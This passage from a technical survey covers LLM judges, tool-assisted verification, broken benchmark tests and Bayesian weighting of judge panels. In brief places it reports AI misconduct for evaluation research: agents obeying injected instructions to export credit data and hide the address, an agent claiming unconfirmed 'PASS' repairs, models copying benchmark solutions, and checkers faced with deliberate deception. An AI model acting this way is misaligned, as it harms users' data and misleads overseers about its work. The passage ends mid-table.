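| Themis | Yes | 50.2 | 51.1 |
| Think-RM | No | 73.9 | 64.6 |
| RM-R1 | No | 72.4 | 67.7 |
| RRM | No | 70.4 | 67.0 |

The 8B TIR-Judge-Zero leads clearly on RM-Bench, and its score of 72.0 on JudgeBench is about four points above RM-R1's. The survey places TIR-Judge just behind RM-R1 on JudgeBench, probably because of a copying error. The survey's RM-Bench figures are for the 8B TIR-Judge-Zero choosing between two responses, but its JudgeBench figures, including all four category scores, match those that Xu and colleagues report for the 4B TIR-Judge-Distill scoring one response at a time.

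The other three tool-using judges still did worse than the text-only ones. Themis was close to chance on both benchmarks, although it had scored 93.3% on the test that its developers organised around its tools. Findeis and colleagues also tested Themis on their own data, where it scored between 48.0% and 49.5%. They caution that their setup may have caused the low scores, and that Themis's code tool needs unit tests, which ordinary pairs of responses don't include.

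None of these comparisons isolates the effect of tools, because the judges use different base models and training. In Xu and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-8B scored 77.9 on RM-Bench without tools or further training, four points above Think-RM. TIR-Judge's base model therefore already accounted for about four points of its ten-point lead over Think-RM. The training data also ranged from about 10,000 examples for Think-RM to 420,000 for RRM.

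The choice of base model also affects the weaker systems. The Agentic Reward Model, which combines a preference model with correctness checks, scored 51.9 on JudgeBench in the survey, using Llama and Qwen2.5 models. Xu and colleagues ran the same method on Qwen3 and got 59.4.

VerifiAgent gives stronger evidence that a checking procedure can make a judge less accurate. You et al. ran it on Qwen3-8B and got 45.5 on JudgeBench, whereas Xu et al. got 67.5 from the same model with an ordinary prompt. But the two groups ran their tests separately, and a score below 50 on a choice between two responses may mean that some verdicts were tied or unusable.

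Model size can also outweigh the benefit of tools. A text-only version of RRM with 32 billion parameters scored 85.4 on RM-Bench and 76.0 on JudgeBench, better on both than TIR-Judge-Zero, which uses tools but has only 8 billion parameters.

### Four reasons why a check may not help

Tools add little when the packet is sufficient and the judge reads it well, because few errors are left to correct. In the other cases where tools add little, the check itself goes wrong. You et al. list three such failures: the judge may check the wrong claim, its search may return weak evidence, or it may misinterpret what a tool returns.

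TIR-Judge gives an example of a badly written check. A user asked for exactly 150 words in a numbered list, with a capital letter at the start of each item. The response had seven items, each with a bold title. The judge's script searched for a number followed directly by a capital letter, but the asterisks marking the bold text came between them, so it found no items. The judge gave the response 1 out of 10. The script also counted 147 words, so the response didn't deserve full marks, but it plainly contained a list. Xu and colleagues note that counting the items by reading would have been simpler and more reliable.

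Weak retrieval is harder to spot, because the judge still receives a plausible passage. The fact checker in Findeis and colleagues' system uses a language model to decide whether the search results support a claim, and nothing else in the system verifies that decision. The system can therefore treat a claim as checked, and use the result in its final decision, even when the source was poor or the model misread a good one.

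Their code tool has a similar weakness. The interpreter may run several tests, but the model that makes the final decision receives only the last conclusion. If that conclusion rests on a misread test result, the model cannot check it against the original output. Misreading was also the largest source of error for the DeepSeek judge on AJ-Bench's file tasks.

These causes need different remedies. A better search engine won't help a judge that checks the wrong claim, and more tool calls won't help one that misreads the results. When the packet is sufficient, it may be best to skip the check. Deciding when to skip it is part of the wider problem of routing.

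### What a fair comparison holds fixed

To measure what tools add, researchers need to compare judges that differ in nothing else. The studies above show how much the other conditions matter:

- **Base model and training.** Both judges should start from the same model and learn from the same examples, as in Xu and colleagues' test with code execution switched off.
- **Prompt and packet.** A better prompt raised GPT-4o by 15 points on long factual answers. Jiang and colleagues found that, averaged over twelve judges, accuracy on code was 71.4% with the full response and 69.3% with only the code and no comments.
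- **Format and order.** In Jiang and colleagues' tests, swapping the order of the two programs changed a judge's accuracy by up to 14 points. When judges scored each program separately, about half of the comparisons ended in a tie.
- **Reasoning effort.** Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B without its thinking mode and got 60.8 on CodeJudgeBench. Jiang and colleagues, who tested it as a thinking model, got 65.6. Their procedures differed in other ways too, but the gap is more than half of TIR-Judge's lead over its untrained, text-only base.
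- **Missing verdicts.** Researchers should report how often each judge fails to give a usable answer, and count those failures in the same way for both.

Comparing three judges separates the value of the evidence from a judge's skill in seeking it. One judge reads only the packet, another also receives the results of a fixed set of checks, and a third chooses its own checks. In the tests on GPT-4o, the guided procedure raised accuracy on long factual answers, while free access to tools did not. These tests only approximate the three-judge design, because the guided system also chose its tools case by case and used different prompts.

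The results should also show how many wrong verdicts the tools corrected and how many correct ones they made wrong. On 100 pairs, a gain of two points could mean that the tools corrected two errors and introduced none, or that they corrected ten and introduced eight. Developers could adopt the tools in the first case, but in the second they would need to find out what the eight new errors had in common.

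## When a finding counts as verified evidence

Because checks can go wrong, a judge cannot rely on every tool result. An observation counts as verified evidence if others can trace or reproduce it and it bears on the judge's criterion. A saved test log is traceable, but it is not verified evidence about a patch if the tests exercise a different function.

### Observations, readings, reports and opinions

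Suppose a judge has to decide whether a patch fixes the way a program handles dates. Its assessment could contain four kinds of statement:

- **Observation.** The test runner returned "41 passed, 1 failed", with the date that caused the failure.
- **Reading.** The patch mishandles leap years. The judge inferred this from the log and may be wrong.
- **Report of a check.** The judge ran the tests and one failed. Without the log, this is only the judge's word.
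- **Opinion.** The code looks careless about unusual dates.

Only the observation can be verified evidence. A judge's interpretation of it may be more useful, but nobody can check that interpretation unless the judge also keeps the observation. In systems that judge in stages, as You and colleagues point out, a faulty early extraction constrains every later judgment.

A report of a check is easy to mistake for an observation. In *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, Lei and Lei (2026) examined an agent that repairs code on AITRAP, a platform for AI agents, and announces each repair with a mark such as "PASS". They found ten announcements about specific code changes, searched the named files for those changes, and could not confirm them in four cases.

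Those four failures are weaker evidence than they first appear, because some version of the promised code existed in every case. In two cases it was in a different file from the one named, and in a third it was in a directory outside the search. In the fourth, the named file did contain the code, and Lei and Lei cannot reproduce their own negative result, which needs the same scrutiny as the agent's claims. They also operate the agent themselves and never ran the repaired code. Their example still shows why a reader needs the files as well as the announcement.

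### Four conditions for an executed test

An executed test can settle a verdict only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The test ran to completion.
2. Its environment matched the one in which the evaluand should work.
3. It tested the property named in the criterion.
4. The judge, or the software that processes the output, read the result correctly.

Established benchmarks sometimes violate these conditions. *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) screened 267 tasks from existing agent benchmarks, each with an automatic checker, and excluded 45 because their checkers or answer keys were defective. In 35 of these, the software counted skipped tests as passes. In another, a check meant to pass if a browser displayed no alert also passed if the browser failed to start. Both defects violate the first condition, and the correct result would have been "no verdict".

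The test environment can make a correct patch fail or a faulty one pass. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes tests in the original SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, that could fail just because of the operating system or Python version. Such a failure is real, but it is evidence about the test machine rather than the patch.

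A check can also run correctly but test the wrong property. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (2026) examines software that prepares packets for judges of agents. The software had omitted the agent's tool calls, which left 53 of the 60 steps under judgment blank. The packets still matched their recorded hashes, the digital fingerprints used to detect changes to a file, because the hashes showed only that the packets had not changed, not that they were complete. The paper also reports a hash comparison that could never fail, so passing it provided no evidence.

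Ordinary software, like a language model, can misread its input. Yin and colleagues found that a program for reading SWE-bench logs parsed the characters "<-" as a test status. The program also gave full credit when the list of tests was empty, so a patch that changed nothing could pass.

### Unstable tests and wrong sources

A flaky test gives different results when it is run repeatedly on the same work. Yin and colleagues excluded one task because its checker returned opposite verdicts on the same solution in repeated runs. A single run of such a test is not enough to decide a verdict, even if the run finished normally and the judge read the result correctly.

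Repeating a test helps if the judge sets the rule for accepting a result in advance. If a correct program fails a flaky test in one run out of ten, and the runs are independent, the chance of three failures in a row is one in a thousand. But if a faulty program passes one run in ten, and the judge runs the test up to ten times and stops at the first pass, the judge will accept the program about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Repetition also helps less when all the runs share a problem, such as an overloaded server.

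If the evaluated agent could have altered the test or its recorded result, a pass is not verified evidence until someone repeats the test under conditions the agent could not influence.

An exact quotation from a web page or official record is evidence of what the source contained, but the source may be false or out of date. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested how judges handle a source with gaps. They used RFCs, the documents that define internet standards, and the official index that records when one RFC replaces another. Their test answers cited a replaced RFC as if it were still current. Each judge read the titles, dates and abstracts of the replaced RFC and its replacement, with any direct statement of the replacement removed from the abstracts.

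In some runs, the judge also received a line from a copy of the index with half of its 48 replacements deleted. For those 24, the line wrongly listed the old document as "in force". The table shows how many of the 24 errors each judge caught.

| Judge | Documents only | Documents plus the wrong index line |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
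| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four judges did worse with the extra evidence. The index line was an accurate copy of a faulty record, and most judges trusted it over the documents in front of them. Shah and colleagues then changed the line to "no replacement recorded", which was true but did not help. When they presented the line as an unverified note, or warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude again caught most of the errors they had missed with the extra evidence. But the judges also went back to raising false alarms about documents that a newer RFC had amended but not replaced.

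These figures come from only 24 cases in one collection, so they are weak evidence of how often judges trust bad sources elsewhere. They do show that a judge needs to account for what a source can establish. An entry in the index is good evidence that a replacement happened, but a missing entry is good evidence that none happened only if the index is complete.

### Why a failed test and a passed test differ

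A correct program meets every requirement, so one valid failure shows that a program is incorrect. A pass shows only that the program handled the tested cases. For example, a date function that passes on forty dates may still fail on 29 February 2024, and that one failure would show that it has a fault.

This argument assumes that the test checks nothing beyond the requirements. Every correct program then passes, so any program that fails must be incorrect. A pass would be equally decisive only if every incorrect program failed at least one test. Few test suites can guarantee that, because a program can go wrong in more ways than anyone can list.

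The asymmetry reverses when the criterion is that something exists. Finding a cited paper shows that it exists, while a failed search may only mean that the search was poor. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), an automatic checker was right about 46% of 50 citations. Adding a language-model judge that could overrule the checker raised this to 96%. In a larger sample, the judge overruled the checker 45 times to accept a citation as real, and human labels confirmed that the citation was real in 43 of those cases. A rule that treated every failed lookup as proof of fabrication would have rejected those 43 genuine citations.

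### How often benchmark tests are wrong

Software tests often check for more than the task requires, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. This benchmark contains 500 problems from real software projects, and a model's patch counts as a solution if it passes hidden tests. OpenAI had assembled the benchmark in 2024 from 1,699 candidates, with three experts reviewing each candidate to remove unfair tests.

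The audit, published in February 2026, covered 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked the issues they raised. OpenAI concluded that at least 59.4% of the 138 had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions:

- **Unstated details (35.5%).** The tests required a particular implementation that the description did not mention. In one problem, they imported a function called `get_annotation`. A correct patch that used any other name would fail before the tests could examine its behaviour.
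- **Extra functionality (18.8%).** The tests covered more than the description did. In one case, the original code change had fixed three bugs, and the tests checked all three, but the description mentioned only one.
- **Other flaws (5.1%).**

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI audited. OpenAI selected problems that o3 often failed, and those are more likely to have overly strict tests. It found about 82 flawed problems, which is at least 16% of the 500 in the whole benchmark. The selection also made lenient tests harder to find, because a problem that o3 consistently passed due to a lenient test would not have been audited.

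OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, but withdrew that advice after a second audit in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents with access to each task's code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, marking 200 (27.4% of the public tasks) as broken. A parallel review with five engineers per task marked 249 (34.1%) as broken. OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered flaws that the filter had missed.

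This audit also found lenient tests, which let incomplete solutions pass. The engineers considered these the main problem in 9.4% of the public tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review. Passes on those tasks are therefore as doubtful as failures on tasks with strict tests.

The best models scored 80.3% on the public tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model could earn at most 70% from the sound ones, so at least ten points would have come from broken tasks, perhaps because their tests were lenient or because the model guessed or already knew the hidden requirements. OpenAI found examples of such prior knowledge in its first audit. One task required an `edit_only` parameter that the description did not explicitly request, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the software's release notes.

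According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. If a copied patch passes a good test, the pass is evidence that the patch works, but not that the model can solve the problem unaided.

OpenAI has a stake in these results, since its own models compete on both benchmarks and it can blame their failures on flawed tests. But its detailed examples from SWE-bench Verified come from public code, so other researchers can inspect them.

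### Checkers written by language models

When no tests exist, a judge may write its own. Yin and colleagues measured how well 19 models do this on the 222 tasks left after screening. Each model used a task's instructions and environment to write a program that would pass or fail any proposed solution. The researchers ran these programs on 4,993 hidden test cases, which included several correct solutions to many tasks, along with ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to deceive the checker.

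Depending on the model, the checkers accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of correct solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of incorrect ones. GPT-6 Astra had the best balance, accepting 67.4% of correct solutions and rejecting 94.6% of incorrect ones. If half of the solutions are correct and every missing verdict counts as wrong, a pass from its checkers is right about 93% of the time and a failure about 74% of the time. The other 18 models show the same pattern. In practice, a failure from a model-written test can be weaker evidence than a pass, even though a valid failure proves the solution wrong.

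Most of the wrong failures came from conditions that the task never imposed. In one banking task, GPT-6 Astra wrote a checker with a list of permitted tools. The list left out a read-only query that the task allowed, so the checker rejected all nine correct solutions without running them. The model had tried the checker on its own example of a correct solution, but that example did not use the missing query and failed for another reason.

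In a separate set of runs with GPT-6 Astra, about a third of the checkers rejected every solution. Those checkers produced more than 93% of the incorrect failure verdicts. Running a checker on one solution known to be correct would expose this fault, so a failure verdict is more trustworthy if the same checker has already accepted a correct solution.

A checker that accepts one correct solution may still reject others. Another checker passed a correct repair in `query.py` but rejected valid repairs that changed an `__init__.py` file. Yin and colleagues therefore recommend trying other solutions that the task permits. To find checkers that accept wrong solutions, they remove one condition at a time and confirm that at least one verdict changes. This test would catch the hash comparison that could never fail, because removing it would change no verdicts.

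The researchers measured agreement with the benchmarks' own checkers, which may still contain errors after screening. They did not test whether their recommendations produce better checkers.

### Findings by a jury of language models

Some criteria have no executable test, and a panel of language models may have to interpret a conversation instead. Bousetouane (2026), in *EIO-Agents*, proposes a standard way to record what such interpretations rest on. A finding counts as "proven" under its rules only if it meets three conditions:

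1. Code or an identified human made the decision.
2. The finding cites precisely located evidence of what the agent did, such as a record of a tool call. A user's request can supply context, but it cannot show that the agent complied.
3. The check measures the behaviour exactly, or measures something narrower that recurred in every repeat trial.

In one example, a message told an agent that assesses credit applications to export data to an outside email address and then delete the address from its notes. The agent wrote that it had exported the data, but this was only a claim. The finding counted as proven because the tool call was recorded and the agent did the same thing in all five repeat trials. The system recommended blocking the agent's release, a veto that Bousetouane reserves for proven failures and prohibited uses.

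An exam-grading agent followed an injected instruction once but did not do so again in any of five repeat trials. The system left the finding unproven and referred the case to a human. The original tool call is still evidence that the agent followed the instruction that one time. The record has to distinguish an agent that behaves differently on another run from a flaky test.

Bousetouane provides three records of real evaluations, for the credit agent, the exam-grading agent and a healthcare agent. A jury of language models made 47 of the 58 findings in these records. None of those 47 was proven, because the rules never allow a model's decision to count as proof, so this result doesn't measure how often the jury was wrong. Code made the other 11 findings, and only one of them met all three conditions.

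The system rejected 77 jury decisions as invalid because they lacked admissible evidence. Seventy relied only on a quotation that the software could not find in any source, and the other seven relied only on the user's message. In the credit agent's record, 49 of the jury's 184 decisions (about 27%) were invalid. Some of the missing quotations may have been paraphrases or have come from another part of the conversation, so the jurors may not have invented all 70, but nobody could have traced those decisions to their evidence.

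Three records are too few to estimate how often other juries make such errors. Bousetouane is also affiliated with ProofAgent.ai, the company that created EIO-Agents and the software that produced the records.

### "Unverified" and "uncertain"

A judge that must answer "pass" or "fail" cannot report that its evidence is insufficient. DoorDash, a delivery company, encountered this problem when it used language models to fill gaps in its product catalogue. *TRACE* (Kumar, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which one agent proposes a value, such as a product's size, and a second agent checks the evidence for it.

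At first, the second agent could only pass or fail each value. Human reviewers confirmed 98.4% of the values it passed. But where the agent and the reviewers disagreed, 87.8% of the disagreements were about correct values that the agent had failed. Kumar and colleagues kept the standard for a pass and divided the old "fail" into three verdicts:

- **Fail** means that the evidence contradicts the value or that the cited source does not support it.
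- **Unverified** means that the value is plausible and nothing contradicts it, but the agent cannot confirm it for the exact product.
- **Uncertain** means that the evidence conflicts or is ambiguous.

Suppose the first agent proposes that a cordless drill has a 4 Ah battery. If the second agent finds only a page about a similar drill, the value is unverified. If two pages about the exact drill give different capacities, the value is uncertain. Both verdicts are abstentions, but an unverified value needs better evidence, while an uncertain one needs someone to decide which source to trust.

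The second agent also checks a value's claimed source. If the first agent attributes a value to the shop's catalogue and the catalogue does not support it, the second agent must fail the value, even if a web page might confirm it. Otherwise, a false report about the evidence could pass just because the value is right.

DoorDash publishes values marked "pass" or "unverified", blocks those marked "fail" and sends the "uncertain" ones to a person. It also blocks any value for which the first agent reported low confidence. The high pass accuracy is weak evidence of the judge's skill, because 98.2% of the proposed values in the same human-labelled dataset were correct anyway. For electronics and home improvement products, Kumar and colleagues report that 97.4% of values were marked "pass" or "unverified", but they do not give the share marked "unverified", so readers cannot tell how many values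 had direct support.

Publishing unverified values may be reasonable when most proposals are correct and an error does little harm. It would be riskier for allergens, since a wrong value can have serious consequences, as Kumar and colleagues note. Because their system keeps the verdict separate from the decision to publish, a company could hold back unverified allergen information without changing what "unverified" means.

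## How to weigh verdicts that rest on different evidence

Suppose three text-only judges approve a patch and a fourth judge, which ran the tests, rejects it. A majority vote accepts the patch because it gives an impression the same weight as a test result. A better rule weighs each verdict by how well it separates good outputs from bad ones, and Bayes' theorem gives that weight.

### Likelihood ratios as weights

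The starting point is the prior odds, the odds that an output is good before any judge has looked at it. If 60% of outputs are good, the prior odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. A verdict v changes the odds as follows:

P(good | v) / P(bad | v) = [P(good) / P(bad)] × [P(v | good) / P(v | bad)]

The last factor is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the verdict if the output is good divided by its probability if the output is bad. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the output is good, one below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

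With several judges, the formula needs the probability of the whole set of verdicts. This is simple to calculate if the judges' errors are independent, meaning that once we know whether the output is good, one judge's verdict tells us nothing more about another's. The ratios then multiply:

final odds = prior odds × LR₁ × LR₂ × … × LRₙ

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Each verdict becomes a vote with weight log LR, and the panel accepts the output if the total, including the log of the prior odds, exceeds a threshold. The threshold is zero if both kinds of error are equally bad. If accepting a bad output is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, the panel should accept only when the final odds that the output is good exceed 9 to 1, meaning a probability above 90%.

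If a judge is right with probability p on good and bad outputs alike, its verdict gets the weight log(p / (1 − p)). *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) showed that a vote with these weights gives a group its best chance of being right when members err independently and the prior odds are even. Shapley and Grofman acknowledge that engineers already knew the mathematics from work on pattern recognition.

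One of their examples is a group of five people, two of whom are right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time. Following one of the best members gives the right answer 90% of the time. A simple majority does worse, at 87.7%, and the weighted vote does better, at 92.7%. In the weighted vote, the two best members decide the answer when they agree, and the other three break the tie when they don't, so even weak judges improve the result.

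A judge's weight depends only on its own accuracy, but its influence also depends on the rest of the panel. In a panel with accuracies of 55%, 60% and 70%, the third judge outweighs the other two combined, so the panel should always follow that judge. If the first judge's accuracy rises to 65%, a simple majority becomes the best rule, although the third judge's weight hasn't changed.

### A flag against several approvals

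The same calculation applies to the patch, starting from even odds that it is good. If text-only judges are right 70% of the time, each approval multiplies those odds by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. The tool-using judge flags 95% of bad outputs and 2% of good ones, so a flag divides the odds by 0.95/0.02, or 47.5.

| Text-only verdicts | Odds from approvals alone | Odds after the flag | Chance the output is good |
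|---|---|---|---|
| Three independent approvals | 12.7 | 0.27 | 21% |
| Five independent approvals | 69.2 | 1.46 | 59% |
| Five approvals worth two independent votes | 5.4 | 0.11 | 10% |

On the log scale, the flag weighs as much as about 4.6 approvals, so five approvals can outweigh it but three can't. The tool-using judge needs separate weights for flags and passes because a pass is weaker evidence than a flag. A pass multiplies the odds by 0.98/0.05, or 19.6, and weighs as much as 3.5 approvals.

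In the last row, the text-only judges tend to make the same mistakes, so their five approvals count as only two effective votes, meaning they carry as much information as approvals from two independent judges. The output then has a 10% chance of being good, which is lower than after three independent approvals. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found this kind of overlap in a real panel.

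Shapley and Grofman also suggest grouping correlated voters into blocs, so that errors in one bloc are independent of errors in another. They then find the best rule within each bloc and weight the bloc as a single voter. A developer could apply this to the five text-only judges by measuring how often all five approve. If they all approve 45% of good outputs and 8% of bad ones, their joint approval has a likelihood ratio of 5.6, whatever the accuracy of each judge. This method needs enough labelled cases to measure how the judges vote together.

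Correlation can also make agreement a bad sign. In another of Shapley and Grofman's examples, one of three voters, nobody knows which, is certain to be wrong, and the other two are usually right. If the vote splits, the majority is probably right, but if all three agree, they must be wrong. Adding up weights can't produce this rule, because more support for an answer would always make it look more likely.

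### How the numbers affect the result

The result in this example depends heavily on the rate of false alarms. If the tool-using judge flagged 10% of good outputs instead of 2%, its flag would have a ratio of only 9.5, and the chance that the output is good after three approvals would rise from 21% to 57%. Missing more bad outputs matters much less. If the judge caught only 80% of them, the chance would rise from 21% to 24%. A developer who wants to rely on flags should therefore check how often the tests reject correct work.

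A false-alarm rate as low as 2% is hard to measure. In a trial on 100 outputs known to be good, a judge with this rate would raise two false alarms on average, but it could raise none or five by chance. A developer who saw none might wrongly conclude that a flag proves an output is bad.

Real judges with tools may also provide much weaker evidence. In Shi and colleagues' tests on file tasks, DeepSeek with tools flagged 51% of the failed trajectories and 9% of the successful ones. It was therefore about 5.7 times as likely to flag a failed trajectory as a successful one, and three independent approvals from judges with 70% accuracy would outweigh its flag.

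The prior odds matter too. If 90% of outputs are good, three approvals and the original flag leave a 71% chance that this one is good. If a judge has already taken the base rate into account, the formula would count it twice. Developers can avoid this by measuring how often each judge flags good outputs and bad ones, as the likelihood ratio requires.

### Weights that change from case to case

A tool-using judge gets a high weight because of what it observes with its tools, but the tools sometimes fail. The test runner may crash or the web page may not load. If the judge still gives a verdict, it has judged that item from text alone and should get a text-only judge's weight for it.

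Suppose the tool works in 80% of cases, and the judge is right 70% of the time when the tool fails. A developer who ignores the difference would find that the judge flags 90% of bad outputs and 7.6% of good ones. The resulting average ratio is wrong in both situations:

| The judge's flag | Likelihood ratio in favour of "bad" | Chance the output is good after three approvals |
|---|---|---|
| The tool worked | 47.5 | 21% |
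| The tool failed | 2.3 | 84% |
| One average weight for both | 11.8 | 52% |

The panel is undecided in every case with the average weight, but with separate weights it would usually reject the output when the tool worked and accept it when the tool failed. To use separate weights, the software must record whether each verdict rests on a valid observation, and developers must measure error rates with and without such an observation. The 84% is also an optimistic estimate, because a judge without its tool reads the same packet as the others and may share their errors.

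If a judge abstains when its tool fails, the simplest approach is to leave that judge out of the sum. This is correct only if the tool fails equally often on good and bad outputs. A program with an infinite loop may cause the test runner to time out, so a timeout can be evidence of a fault. The developer should then measure a likelihood ratio for timeouts as well.

A judge's weight should also depend on the criterion. A judge that runs unit tests should get a high weight on whether a function returns the right value, but not on whether its documentation is clear. TIR-Judge-Zero was much better at judging mathematics than factual accuracy, so a single weight for both would be too low for mathematics and too high for factual accuracy.

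### When an observation makes opinions redundant

Some observations should end the vote. In the eucalyptus example, the word count showed that the poem was too short. If five text-only judges had estimated that the poem was long enough, their estimates would no longer matter, however accurate those judges usually were. Statisticians say that the observation "screens off" the opinions from the truth:

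P(good | observation, opinions) = P(good | observation)

The opinions are evidence about the poem's length only until someone counts the words. Among cases with the same count, their likelihood ratio is 1, so their weight is zero.

Treating an observation as conclusive is different from giving it a high weight. In the worked example, five independent approvals outweighed a flag with a ratio of 47.5. No number of approvals can outweigh an observation that settles the question, so a panel that adds votes to a conclusive test result is making a mistake. The approvals counted in the worked example because the tool-using judge sometimes flagged good outputs and the text-only judges' errors were independent of its own.

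Verdicts based only on an observation add no evidence beyond it, even if the observation is fallible. Suppose three judges reject a program only because the log of a flaky test shows a failure. The panel should count that failure once, with the weight appropriate to a flaky test, rather than count the log and the three verdicts as four separate pieces of evidence.

An observation screens off opinions only on the question it answers. If a test leaves part of the criterion unchecked, opinions can still add information about that part.

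### Estimating reliability without an answer key

To calculate likelihood ratios, developers need error rates, and they usually get these by comparing verdicts with known answers. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate error rates when nobody has the answers. They were working with patient records, in which several observers' reports may be the only evidence of a patient's true response. Applied to a panel of judges, the method works like this:

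1. Make a first guess at which outputs are good, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat the guesses as correct and estimate how often each judge errs on good outputs and on bad ones.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is good.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing, counting an output with a 70% chance of being good as 70% good and 30% bad.

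The method keeps separate error rates for good and bad outputs, so it can weight a judge's flags and passes differently. It also infers the correct verdict from agreement among judges. This is reasonable when judges err independently, because several of them will then rarely make the same mistake.

A panel with only one tool-using judge can violate this assumption badly. Suppose that of 100 outputs, 30 have visible faults, 20 have faults that only a test would reveal, and 50 are good. Three text-only judges flag the 30 with visible faults and pass the other 70. The tool-using judge again flags 95% of bad outputs and 2% of good ones.

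The first majority vote labels 70 outputs as good, including the 20 with hidden faults. The tool-using judge flagged about 20 of these 70, so it appears to raise false alarms on 29% of good outputs, although its real rate is 2%. The estimated ratio for its flags falls from 47.5 to about 3.3. The text-only judges appear to be perfect because the labels came from their own verdicts, so further repetitions can't correct the mistake.

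This example is deliberately extreme, but correlated errors also cause problems in practice. On MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reports 70.7% accuracy for Dawid and Skene's method and 72.0% for a majority vote. On the other three datasets, the method did slightly better than the majority vote on one and about the same on two.

Later versions of the method can account for each item's difficulty, but *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that they typically still assume that errors are independent. That paper models the dependence between judges directly. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that the problem is especially relevant to language models because they share training data and model families. A developer can also check some outputs independently and hold their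 labels fixed, so that the estimates don't rest on agreement alone.

### Calibrating a panel with known answers

Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, estimates reliability from a calibration set, a sample of cases with known answers. Each case is a choice between two responses, A and B. If judge k answered n_k of these cases and got c_k right, its weight is:

w_k = log[(c_k + 1) / (n_k − c_k + 1)]

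The method adds w_k when the judge chooses A, subtracts it when the judge chooses B, and skips the judge if its verdict is missing. The logistic function σ converts the total into a probability that A is better. Adding 1 to each count keeps small samples from producing extreme weights. For example, a judge that got all ten calibration cases right receives a ratio of 11 to 1, whereas the raw counts would give it an infinite weight.

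This formula uses one accuracy for each judge. That suits choices between two responses in random order, but it ignores any difference in how strong a flag and a pass are as evidence. The tool-using judge in the worked example is right 96.5% of the time overall when half the outputs are good. A single weight based on this figure gives both verdicts a ratio of 27.6, and the chance that the output is good after three approvals and a flag becomes 32% instead of 21%.

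Li tested the method on four benchmarks, with panels of 38 to 174 language-model judges and reward models. One measure was negative log-likelihood (NLL), the average of −log(the probability given to the correct answer). Lower values are better, and a panel that always answered "50%" would score 0.693. The results for JudgeBench, before any further correction, were:

| Panel and rule | Accuracy | NLL |
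|---|---|---|
| All 38 judges, majority vote | 70.4% | 0.568 |
| All 38 judges, Li's weights | 73.9% | 1.224 |
| Three most accurate judges, Li's weights | 80.3% | 0.501 |

The weights improved the full panel's choices but made its probabilities worse than a constant 50%. The panel gave its choice a probability of at least 90% on 87% of the pairs, but only 77.7% of those choices were correct. This overconfidence is expected when correlated votes are added as if they were independent, because each judge adds to the total even when its vote repeats information from the others.

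Li therefore adds a correction, called beta calibration, that adjusts the combined probability p to match the known answers:

g(p) = σ(a log p + b log(1 − p) + c)

The calibration set determines a, b and c. After this correction, the full panel scored an NLL of 0.016 on JudgeBench, compared with 0.019 for the five most accurate judges. On RewardBench 2 the scores were 0.006 and 0.013. Li concludes that developers with labelled data should usually keep their weaker judges and calibrate the whole panel.

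In theory, weak judges are worth keeping. Li shows that additional verdicts can't worsen the best possible probability estimate, and that they leave it unchanged exactly when they add no information about the truth beyond what the other verdicts provide. Even a judge that is right only 30% of the time is useful, since reversing its verdicts gives 70% accuracy. But this result assumes that the developer knows exactly how the verdicts relate to the truth. In practice, the developer has to estimate the reliability of every extra judge from a limited calibration set.

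The calibrated scores are weaker evidence than they seem. On JudgeBench, beta calibration raised the accuracy of an ordinary majority vote from 70.4% to 100%. The correction uses only the panel's combined score, so it can't identify which majorities are mistaken. Most likely, the correct response was coded as the same option in every pair, and calibration shifted the scores toward that option regardless of the judges' votes. If so, we can learn little from the calibrated comparisons about the value of weak judges. The overconfidence before calibration doesn't depend on this coding, because Li's weights treat the two options symmetrically.

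Calibration also requires labelled cases that resemble the new ones. NLL fell to 0.075 when Li calibrated on hard pairs and tested on easy ones, but only to 0.49 when Li calibrated on easy pairs and tested on hard ones. A panel calibrated on easy patches may therefore remain overconfident about difficult ones. Li didn't test a panel in which only some judges have tool results, so developers of such panels would still need to calibrate the two kinds of verdict separately.

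### Keeping a share of belief for "unresolved"

A probability of 50% can mean that a panel has no useful evidence or that it has strong evidence on both sides. *AUDITFLOW* (Wang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called evidential reasoning to distinguish these situations. Its system checks numbers in company accounts. For example, a company may report total assets of 100 when its current and noncurrent assets, 60 and 45, add up to 105.

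Two language-model agents investigate each number, one starting from the accounting rules and the other from the company's filing. Both can call deterministic checkers, which are ordinary programs that test the rules. If the agents disagree about the verdict or the rules involved, a third agent without tools tells them what to investigate further, for up to three rounds. The system then converts each agent's report into shares of belief that add up to 1:

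| Agent's report | Violation | Consistent | Unresolved |
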